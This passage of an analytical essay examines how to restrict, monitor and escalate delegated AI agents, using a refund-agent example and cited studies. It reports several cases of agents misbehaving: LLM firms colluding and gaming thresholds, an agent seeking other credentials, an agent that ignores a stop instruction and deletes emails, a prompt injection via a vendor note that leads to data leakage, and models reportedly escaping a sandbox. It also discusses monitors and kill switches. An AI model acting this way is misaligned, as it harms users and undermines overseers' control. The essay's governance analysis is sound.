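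*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes to reduce this problem by issuing fewer lasting credentials. Agents would keep standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when a task needs it and lose it when the task ends, and some tasks would also require a person's approval. The refund agent might then get permission to pay one approved refund instead of continuous access to the account. If each permission lasted five minutes, a cut would take full effect within five minutes even if the retailer forgot to cancel any permissions.

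Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "circuit breakers" that would cancel all active access tokens along a chain of agents when monitoring flags suspicious behaviour or an agent's reputation score suddenly drops. An agent that delegates work should give its sub-agent only the permissions the smaller task needs, and in some cases an outside checker should approve the transfer.

This subset rule has to keep holding after the transfer. Suppose the refund agent let a sub-agent pay up to $200 while its own limit was $375. If the retailer then cuts only the refund agent's limit, to $100, the sub-agent can pay twice as much as the agent that appointed it. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, developed in the model risk team at Barclays, for controlling agents while they run. When the system restricts an agent's tools, it may also have to withdraw the matching permissions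 from every sub-agent, so that the agent cannot get around the restriction by delegating.

A chain can exceed what the principal intended even if every link follows the rule. Ten sub-agents with a limit of $100 each could together pay one customer $1,000. Shajari leaves such combined effects to future work, and ACCA's own rules for sub-agents exist only as a specification. The permission rules in *Intelligent AI Delegation* are likewise a proposal for others to build and test.

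### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Cutting authority in the middle of a task can do harm of its own. Wang, Singhal and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that has made one trade and not yet made the second trade that would offset its risk. Shutting the agent down at that moment leaves the bank exposed. MI9 therefore offers four kinds of containment short of termination:

- **State-preserving monitoring** lets the agent keep working but records more of what it does and has a person check high-risk decisions.
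- **Planning intervention** lets the agent finish its current task but not start new plans or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
- **Tool restriction** takes away some tools, or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access to a database.
- **Execution isolation** moves the agent to a controlled environment, where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

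These measures change different parts of a grant. For the refund agent, monitoring would add required approvals, planning intervention would reduce autonomy, tool restriction would remove actions or resources, and isolation would change the environment. Once isolated, the agent would still process refunds, but no customer would receive them, so the retailer would have to handle those claims some other way.

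MI9's choice among the four depends on the violation and the agent's risk tier, so a serious violation can lead straight to isolation, without milder sanctions first. The risk tier is based on 12 scores, each from 0 to 3, for capabilities such as planning and memory. Dividing their total by 36 gives an index between 0 and 1. If the refund agent scored 10 in total, its index would be 0.28, in the second-lowest of four tiers. The index would be the same whether the agent could pay $10 or $10,000, so Wang, Singhal and colleagues advise institutions to weigh the business impact as well.

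MI9 and ACCA can lead to different outcomes for unfinished work. MI9's planning intervention would let the agent complete its current task, while ACCA would reject any remaining step that relied on an approval from the old version. Tomašev and colleagues would decide by reversibility, with immediate termination or escalation to a person when an irreversible, high-stakes task fails. But the trading example shows that stopping can be hard to reverse too. A better test is to compare the harm of finishing with the harm of stopping. If the refund agent is about to pay a doubtful $250 claim, stopping makes an honest customer wait a day, while finishing may lose the money for good. If the agent has cancelled a customer's store credit but not yet sent the replacement cash, the retailer should make sure that somebody completes the exchange.

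The tests of MI9 do not show whether gradual containment leaves unfinished work in a better state than a shutdown. Language models wrote the 1,033 test scenarios and the logs of how each control system responded, and a language model judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts while they were happening. Two comparison systems, which combined existing monitoring tools with a policy checker, blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. The comparison favours MI9, because the other two did not receive the records of agents' planning and memory that MI9 relies on. Wang, Singhal and colleagues say that MI9 still needs testing on live systems and against deliberate attacks.

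### Restrictions at US banks

By the autumn of 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting the agents they had built for internal use, according to unnamed banking and industry sources quoted by Hindustan Times. The banks were reacting to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No bank had suffered a similar incident, but in ACCA's terms, the banks had lost some of the evidence that their barriers would hold.

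Support for each measure varies. Four sources described limits on what the agents can reach, such as separation from critical systems. Two reported that banks were restricting agents' credentials, activities and system access, and keeping test environments separate from daily operations. Limits on how long an agent can keep working and on how much work it can do each appear in only one source. Three sources reported that some of the access controls already existed and that banks had tested, strengthened or extended them, so banks were partly enforcing old limits.

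Four sources said banks were also studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials, which would let it keep acting after it lost its own. Banks were also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created. If those processes weren't identified, a sub-agent or a scheduled payment could still run after the agent that set it up was disconnected.

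The report does not name the banks that took these measures or give any results, so it shows what banks thought worth doing but not whether it worked. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, did speak publicly, but about outside agents seeking access to the bank, which he called too risky for clients and for JPMorgan.

One source said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews in case they had to shut an agent down. Without a backup, a bank that shuts down a faulty fraud-detection agent may let through more fraud than the agent was missing.

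The retailer also needs a backup for a partial cut. If a $100 limit sends 40 claims a day to staff and each takes ten minutes, the work will take 400 minutes, nearly a full day for one clerk. If the retailer has no clerk to spare, unpaid claims will pile up, and the sales department will press for the $375 limit to return before anyone knows why the agent's errors tripled.

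## Can the permitted moves and penalties be written down in advance?

The sales department can press for the $375 limit because nobody agreed beforehand what evidence would restore it. The retailer could settle this at launch by listing each restriction it might impose on the refund agent, with the evidence that would trigger it and the evidence that would lift it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) calls such a list a *governance graph*. It is a public document, separate from the agent's software, so the agent's operator and an outside auditor can read the same rules.

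### States, triggers and routes back

A graph for the refund agent might have four states:

| State | What the agent may do | Evidence that moves it to a stricter state | Route back to Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Pay up to $375 | Errors above 4% in a random sample of 300 decisions | |
| Warning | Pay up to $375, while staff check more decisions | A second sample above 4% | One sample at or below 4% |
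| Limited | Pay up to $100 | A third sample above 4% | Two samples at or below 4% |
| Suspended | Pay nothing | | A passed test and a manager's signature |

Pierucci and colleagues write a graph as G = (Q, E, δ), where Q is the set of states and E is the set of permitted transitions. The function δ gives the next state, based on the current state and a signal from the agent's observable behaviour. For example:

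δ(Warning, sample above 4%) = Limited

Only moves in E can happen. Under this graph, one bad sample could not take the agent straight from Active to Suspended, even if it alarmed the finance department. A transition can also have a cooldown, a minimum wait before the same agent can make that move again.

Unlike an instruction, the graph specifies consequences. Pierucci and colleagues use a distinction from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in which a norm specifies who must do what and when, and a rule adds an "or else". "Do not pay more than $100" in the agent's instructions is a norm. It becomes a rule when the retailer adds a penalty for paying more.

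A much smaller graph, with only Active and Suspended states, would need about three settings, but the retailer would have to choose between ignoring a slightly higher error rate and stopping all refunds. Pierucci and colleagues estimate that three states need about nine settings and four states need at least 18. More states allow a more proportionate response, but someone has to choose every setting, and a complicated graph is harder to check.

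### One firm's route through the graph

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also titled *Institutional AI*, built a working graph to discourage collusion between simulated firms. Each market is a Cournot competition with two firms and two products. In every round, a language model decides how much of each product its firm will make, and prices fall as total output rises.

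Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. Under the market's demand formula, each firm would earn about $1,444 a round if they competed. If they divided the market, so that each made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each would earn $1,800. Suppose they do this:

1. Firm 1 starts in Active. The monitoring software finds that each firm has one product to itself.
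2. Firm 1 moves to Warning. It receives a public notice that it is under review for several rounds, but pays nothing.
3. The division continues, and Firm 1 moves to Fined. The first fine is 35% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, so the firm loses $630. Repeated violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%.
4. If the firms keep coordinating for enough consecutive rounds, Firm 1 moves to Suspended. It can produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
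5. When the suspension expires, Firm 1 returns to Active.

A firm can also return to Active from an earlier stage. A warning expires with time. A fined firm can earn a credit through two consecutive rounds of recovery and use it to lower its fine rate, passing briefly through a "Credited" state before it returns to Active. The graph blocks this relief while either product is too concentrated in one firm.

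Of these penalties, only Suspended narrows a firm's authority. A firm in Warning or Fined may still do everything it could do before, although some of it costs more. The refund agent's graph therefore has a Limited state instead of Fined. The return from Suspended is also questionable, because a firm that has produced nothing for five rounds has given no evidence that it will now compete.

### Detector and enforcer

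The graph needs one program to find violations and another to impose penalties. The detector, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the Oracle, looks only at public results such as quantities and market shares. It uses fixed formulas, with no language model involved, to check for four signals:

- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction;
- the firms' outputs stay unusually close for several rounds;
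- one firm dominates a product;
- a firm concentrates on one product.

When a signal crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence. A published decision procedure then sends a transition request to the enforcer, called the Controller. The Controller checks that the graph contains the transition, that the firm is in the right state and that any cooldown has ended. If so, it moves the firm to the new state, applies the penalty and records both in a log. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the rules. Any edit to the rules would change the fingerprint, so an auditor can tell which version was in force.

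At the retailer, the team that samples refunds would be the detector, and the payment program would be the enforcer. If the team made a mistake, it could start a case but could not impose a penalty outside the rules. The agent could still receive an undeserved penalty, because the payment program would check only whether the rules allowed it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to keep false alarms low and accepted that the Oracle would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

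### The deterrence condition

For a profit-seeking firm, collusion stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S is the expected loss when it does. In the market above, Δπ is $1,800 − $1,444 = $356. Suppose a colluding firm has a 50% chance of a fine in each round. A 35% fine costs it $630, an expected loss of $315, so collusion is still profitable. A 75% fine costs it $1,350, an expected loss of $675, which is more than the $356 it gains by colluding.

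The gain and the penalty have to cover the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define Δπ per round but p over a monitoring window, which could be longer. If a firm colludes for five rounds before a single fine arrives, it gains $1,778, so a 75% fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The initial warning carries no fine, so it also lets a firm collude for some rounds without penalty.

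False alarms also weaken deterrence, but the condition omits them. If an honest firm faces the same fine with probability f, honesty has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ Δπ. With a 75% fine, a 50% chance of catching a colluder and a 30% chance of fining an honest firm, the left side is only $270, so collusion would be profitable again.

The condition also assumes a delegate that responds to losses. The simulated firms were instructed to maximise profit and kept notes from round to round, so a fine in round 6 could affect a decision in round 7. The refund agent has no such motive and may not remember yesterday's penalty. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, treats sanctions on agents without memory as containment. A lower limit would contain the refund agent in the same way. A fine might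 still work on the agent's supplier, which can fix the model.

### The Cournot experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market under three regimes:

- In the ungoverned regime, the firms had no rules about collusion.
- In the written prohibition regime, each firm's prompt forbade collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It also warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored.
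- In the enforced graph regime, the Oracle and Controller were active, and each firm received a notice every round with its current status.

The runs used three language models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three configurations, the same model ran both firms, and in the other three, two different models competed. Each configuration ran 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime. The firms could not message each other.

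The outcome was a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far two measures exceed their values under competition. *Concentration* is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, so an equal split scores 0.5 and a monopoly scores 1. *Specialisation* measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two products. For example, a run is severe if specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level or concentration is more than 80% above it.

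| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Highest specialisation above competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The enforced graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, while the written prohibition had mixed effects. The prohibition lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

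The difference between the graph and the other regimes is unlikely to be due to chance. Runs of the same model resemble one another, so the safest test treats the six configurations as six observations. If the graph made no difference, all six would shift in the same direction about 3% of the time, which is the lowest figure this test can produce with six observations.

The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended firms 12 times, and took at least one action in 81 of the 90 runs. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. The firms earned 30 credits and used 24. Fines averaged nearly five per run, so the threat of a fine evidently did not keep most firms compliant by itself.

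The Controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for enough consecutive rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the graph favors reversible penalties. The refusals show that the enforcer could block a severe penalty when its conditions were not met, but no runs tested a looser requirement, so the results don't establish whether the refusals were right. The decision procedure requested about 20 suspensions for each one it got, which may also just mean that it was badly matched to the rules on suspension.

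### What the tiers measure

The two measures that determine the tier are also among the signals the Oracle punishes. A firm that learns to avoid fines will therefore tend to score as less collusive, even if it finds another way to soften competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds.

The published settings leave some room for gaming. A fined firm can get relief once concentration falls to 0.65, compared with about 0.54 under competition. One firm could therefore keep 77% of a product's sales and still get relief, although the tier scale would rate that market as moderately collusive. Average concentration under the graph was about 0.63, just below the limit. Firms aiming for the limit could produce that average, but it does not prove that they did, because individual results could vary widely.

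A high tier also doesn't necessarily mean that customers pay more. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms did this with opposite products, the market would be in tier 4, but total output would be higher than under competition and the price would be $57.50 instead of $63.33.

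The profit figures don't show whether the ungoverned firms were exploiting customers. The two firms together earned an average of $79,829 per run without governance and $66,815 under the graph, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report how many rounds a run lasted. If each run lasted 30 rounds, the ungoverned firms together earned about $2,661 a round, less than the $2,889 they would have earned by competing.

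*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that outcomes cannot identify collusion, because collusion depends on how each firm would react if the other undercut it. Two firms may keep prices high because each would punish the other for cutting them, or because both have misread the market. A fine meant to deter collusion may do little to correct a misreading.

Profits can also be a misleading measure of collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a pricing experiment that used a profit-based scale, where 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly. A prompt telling a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.19, but the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90, close to the monopoly price of $1.93. The score fell because the firms priced badly and made less profit, and customers were worse off.

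### Fines or notices?

The enforced graph combined fines with a notice every round, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Each notice gave the firm's status, its penalties, the other firm's status and advice to recover by diversifying across products. A firm that followed this advice would move to a lower tier, even if no fine were ever deducted from its profits.

One published notice, from round 25 of a GPT-5 Mini run, listed a firm's penalty rate as 100% of profits, but the firm's last fine dated from round 11. The firm apparently spent the 14 rounds in between under threat of a fine without paying a new one. To find out what the fines added, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would need one set of runs with notices but no fines and another with fines but no notices, but they report neither.

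A later experiment comes closer to this comparison. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had the model DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for two competing firms. On his index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, the index averaged 0.57 without regulation. It fell to 0.24 when the prompt warned that the market was monitored, and to 0.08 when a hidden penalty reduced the profits of firms that kept prices high. The notes contained no clear sign that the firms had noticed a regulator, so a penalty can apparently work without any warning. But each average comes from only seven runs, and Garra did not test whether the difference between the warning and the penalty could be due to chance.

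*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a contrary result. In its experiments, a notice that behaviour would be monitored lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.28, while fines set by a language model acting as a "Warden" lowered it only to 0.39. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. The Warden's fines were usually a few per cent of profits, whereas the graph's fines started at 35%. Garra's penalties also averaged under 5% of profits by the end of his runs, but they followed a formula and rose with the overcharge. A predictable link between conduct and penalty may therefore matter as much as the size of the fine, although none of these experiments tests that directly.

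The weak result for the written prohibition may not hold for other models either. In the same pricing experiments, GPT-5.4 responded better than the small DeepSeek model to instructions not to collude. The three models in the Cournot experiment were not their developers' most capable, and the experiment tested only one wording of the prohibition.

The graph, by contrast, had been tuned several times. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based the thresholds on theory, refined them in pilot runs, and compared several versions of the penalties and credits to find those that reduced severe collusion. They fixed the final version before the 90 runs, so they did not fit it to the results they report. However, those runs tested the graph only in the kind of market it was tuned for. Markets with three or more firms, or with firms that can talk to each other, remain untested. A retailer could tune its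 own graph on last year's refunds, but those records would not include methods that fraudsters have adopted since.

### Applying the rules and changing them

The Cournot experiment tests whether a fixed set of rules can govern how agents behave. Every warning, fine and suspension moved a firm within the graph or changed its penalties there. Pierucci and colleagues kept the graph itself fixed by design, and they leave improving it, which they call *meta-governance*, to future research. Only the researchers changed the rules, and they did so during the pilot runs.

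Applying the retailer's rules and changing them can be easy to confuse, because either can restore the agent's $375 limit. Suppose the agent is in Limited and its latest sample shows 5% errors. It could return to Active because its next two samples come in at 4% or less. Or a manager could raise the threshold from 4% to 6%, so that two more samples at 5% would be enough. In the second case, the agent's work has not improved, and the retailer has accepted a higher error rate. The payment program can apply the existing threshold by itself, but raising it needs a formal review.

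A fixed graph also covers only the problems its designers thought of. The refund agent's graph responds to errors in sampled refund decisions. If the agent started reading payroll records while its refunds stayed accurate, no transition would apply, and it would remain in Active until someone with the authority to block its access did so.

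## When should a decision go to a person instead?

Lowering the refund agent's limit sends more claims to staff. The retailer may also want staff to review some claims below the limit if they are unusual or a mistake would be hard to undo. In both cases, escalation prevents a loss only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the claim.

### Reasons to escalate

The retailer could use five criteria:

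| Criterion | The claim goes to a person when | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount at stake | It exceeds a set sum | Fraudsters can claim slightly less |
| Irreversibility | The retailer could not recover the money | Nearly every cash refund qualifies |
| Novelty | The launch test included no claims of this type | Someone has to keep a list of what the test covered |
| Uncertainty | The order record contradicts the customer's story | The agent can be confident and wrong |
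| Cumulative effect | The customer's refunds this month pass a total | The check needs a record of earlier claims |

In some settings, irreversible actions are rare enough to send every one to a person. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that only 0.8% of about a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible. However, a language model classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. Irreversible actions would make up a much larger share of a refund agent's work.

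Many software practitioners already check an agent's requests more carefully when they are risky or unexpected. Among 107 surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% said they do this for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% for unexpected requests.

The cumulative effect is the hardest criterion to apply, because no single request reveals it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

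Ordinary access control decides each request separately, so it misses violations that depend on a series of requests (Tallam, 2026, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*). A rule such as "send nothing outside the company after reading confidential material" can be enforced only by remembering what happened earlier in the session. Splitting a large refund into instalments gets past a per-refund limit for the same reason.

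### The agent's own judgement

An agent that asks for help when it is unsure can prevent mistakes. Anthropic studied 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

Dangerous errors are often those an agent makes confidently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. Another agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

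Telling an agent to ask first does not guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

The retailer should therefore build into the payment program the triggers it can check from its own records, such as the amount and the customer's monthly total. The agent can add claims to the clerk's queue when it is uncertain, but it should not remove any, however confident it is.

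### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger. The retailer should escalate a claim if:

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of review

The loss here is what an uncaught error would cost. Dividing by the first two terms gives the smallest loss worth reviewing:

threshold = cost of review ÷ (error probability × catch rate)

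Suppose a ten-minute review costs $6 and the clerk catches 80% of errors. Suppose also that 10 of the 100 daily refund claims exceed $375 and 40 exceed $125.

| | At launch | Some months later |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | 6% |
| Threshold | $375 | $125 |
| Reviews per day | 10 | 40 |
| Daily cost of review | $60 | $240 |

At the launch error rate, reviewing a $250 claim prevents an expected loss of $4, which is less than the review costs. At an error rate of 6%, the review prevents an expected loss of $12 and is worth its cost. The $375 limit was reasonable at launch, but the same reasoning now supports a lower one.

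The other criteria fit into this rule because novelty and uncertainty raise the probability of error, and irreversibility raises the loss. If the retailer could usually recover half of a wrong payment, the threshold would double to $250. For a series of small refunds to one customer, the rule applies to the total.

A single threshold wastes effort when errors cluster in one type of case. In the earlier example, the 10 daily claims for parcels that never arrived accounted for four of the six errors. Their error rate is 40%, so any of them above about $19 is worth reviewing. The error rate for the other 90 is 2.2%, which raises the threshold to about $338.

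The rule omits the harm the clerk does by refusing valid claims. Suppose the clerk refuses 2% of valid claims, and each refusal costs $50 in lost business. That adds about $0.94 to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from $125 to about $145.

### How much review a quality target needs

The cost rule may call for more reviews than the staff can do, or for too few to reach a promised standard. Azevedo gives a lower bound on the share of outputs that people must review. If they review a share *k*, the success rate rises from the raw rate to:

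raw rate + *k* × (1 − raw rate) × catch rate

To reach a target, *k* must therefore satisfy:

*k* ≥ (target − raw rate) ÷ ((1 − raw rate) × catch rate)

In Azevedo's example, the raw rate is 0.55, the target is 0.80 and reviewers catch 65% of errors. To reach the target, they must review 0.25 ÷ (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85% of outputs. Reviewing everything would raise the rate only to 0.84, so adding reviewers with the same catch rate could not achieve a target of 0.90. Azevedo concludes that an institution in that position should not delegate the task under its current design. It needs a more capable agent, better reviewers, or a way to split the task into parts that the agent can handle.

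The refund agent is much more accurate, but the bound still requires a lot of review. To get from 94% back to 98% with a clerk who catches 80% of errors, the retailer would have to review 83 of the 100 daily claims. The 40 reviews from the cost rule would reach only about 95.9%. The results differ because the cost rule is based on dollars, while the target counts a wrong $10 refund the same as a wrong $300 one. The retailer also has to start from the raw rate, since masking would make the agent seem to need less review.

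Azevedo's formula assumes that every output is equally likely to be wrong. If the clerk reviewed the 10 missing-parcel claims first, that would fix an average of 3.2 errors a day. Reviewing 45 ordinary claims as well would fix the remaining 0.8 needed to reach 98%, so the retailer would need 55 reviews instead of 83.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Both calculations depend on the catch rate, and 80% looks optimistic given the evidence on AI agents. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they seem to engage more when they judge a whole piece of work. But users can also reject a safe plan because they don't like it.

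A better test is to show people requests they should refuse. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

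| Study and type of review | Share of requests that reviewers should refuse | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing the combined consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Reviewers did worst in the studies where bad requests were rarest, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause. For instance, Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, and some of the unauthorised actions in Yan's study were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Still, a clerk who sees six errors in 100 claims is in a situation more like the testers' than the volunteers', who saw a bad request every other time.

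If the clerk caught 13.6% of errors, the threshold at a 6% error rate would be about $735 instead of $125, so reviewing a $250 claim would lose money. The retailer can measure its clerk's catch rate by adding a few claims it knows are invalid, as Anthropic's study did with commands.

The information on the screen also affects how many unsafe requests people approve. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log. It fell to 24.2% when the prompt also stated the combined consequence ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows").

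Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The gain from the last step, which only reorganised them, could be due to chance. Decisions also took longer with better prompts, with the median rising from 16 seconds to 33, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. For the refund clerk, a useful prompt might show the customer's other recent refunds beside the claim.

### Approval as a habit

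Reviewers may also get worse at catching problems as requests add up. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could be because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so make up more of the later group.

Longer-term evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people over seven months as they carried out 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, which suggests that reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

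Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the study has no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier period to 13.5 hours in the later one, which may reflect a growing backlog.

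Practitioners' self-reports are consistent with approval becoming a habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the user had bypassed review by turning on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups.

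People can supervise an automated system without approving each action. Anthropic's autonomy study found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some interruptions have little to do with safety, though, since in 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

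Asking people less often does not necessarily make them more careful. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 114 of 140 rules. They then received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action individually. Overall, the group with standing rules blocked only 40% of unauthorised actions. The comparison is imperfect, because people who chose "never" did not see those requests, and Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

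If the retailer lowers the threshold, its clerk will have more decisions to review and may catch a smaller share of the errors. If going from 10 to 40 reviews a day cut the clerk's catch rate from 80% to 40%, the threshold would rise from $125 to $250. The retailer therefore has to set the threshold and the clerk's workload together.

### A disagreement among US officials

The government technology news outlet MeriTalk (2026) reported that speakers at a Washington conference on October 21, 2026 disagreed about whether a person must always be involved. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human must always be in the loop and that his agency was taking this approach. Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He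 preferred to restrict the tools' privileges, monitor them continuously, and let them do the work and report back.

Phogat and Rojas may have meant different things by involvement. Phogat spoke of oversight while AI pursues assigned goals, which need not mean approving every action. If Phogat did mean that, the evidence on attention favours Rojas, because an agency could pay people to approve every action and still miss most of the errors. At the retailer, reviewing all 100 claims would take more than two full-time clerks.

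Rojas's alternative, a report after the event, comes too late for a payment that the retailer cannot recover, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand even if routine ones do not. MeriTalk's account includes no figures from either official for errors caught or staff time spent.

### Alternatives to asking a person

Tallam lists six responses between allowing an action and refusing it: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. For a doubtful $250 claim, the retailer's main choices might be:

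| Response | What happens to the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | A clerk decides it | The clerk may approve out of habit |
| Block | The payment program refuses it | Honest customers go unpaid |
| Delay | The money goes out after 24 hours unless someone objects | A delay achieves nothing if nobody looks |
| Sample | The agent pays, and a clerk checks a random few afterwards | Most errors surface after the money has gone, or never |
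| Second automated check | Another program clears or stops it within seconds | It may make the same mistakes as the agent |

Blocking an action does little harm when the agent doesn't need it, as with payroll records, or can try something else. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent is told why an action was blocked and looks for a safer alternative, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software passes the decision to the user.

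Sampling prevents few losses directly. If the clerk checked 10 random claims per day before payment, the retailer would stop about one error every two days. But a random sample gives the retailer the error rate it needs to apply the cost rule, so the retailer should keep some sampling whatever else it does.

The second automated check has the strongest test results, although most come from Anthropic, which sells the product. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. The program that makes the decision receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

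The check did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. A stricter first stage, used alone, would have missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

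An automated check that only refers cases to people cannot do better than those people. In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and escalated 10, including all seven unauthorised ones. The participants then blocked only 54% of those seven, slightly less than the group without the model. Hossain and colleagues' monitor could block actions itself. In a test with one agent, it cut the share of harmful actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

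The retailer also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches its limit on blocked actions, it ends the session because nobody is there to consult. A refund claim can usually wait until morning, so the payment program could hold it overnight for the clerk to decide.

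## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own agents in 2026?

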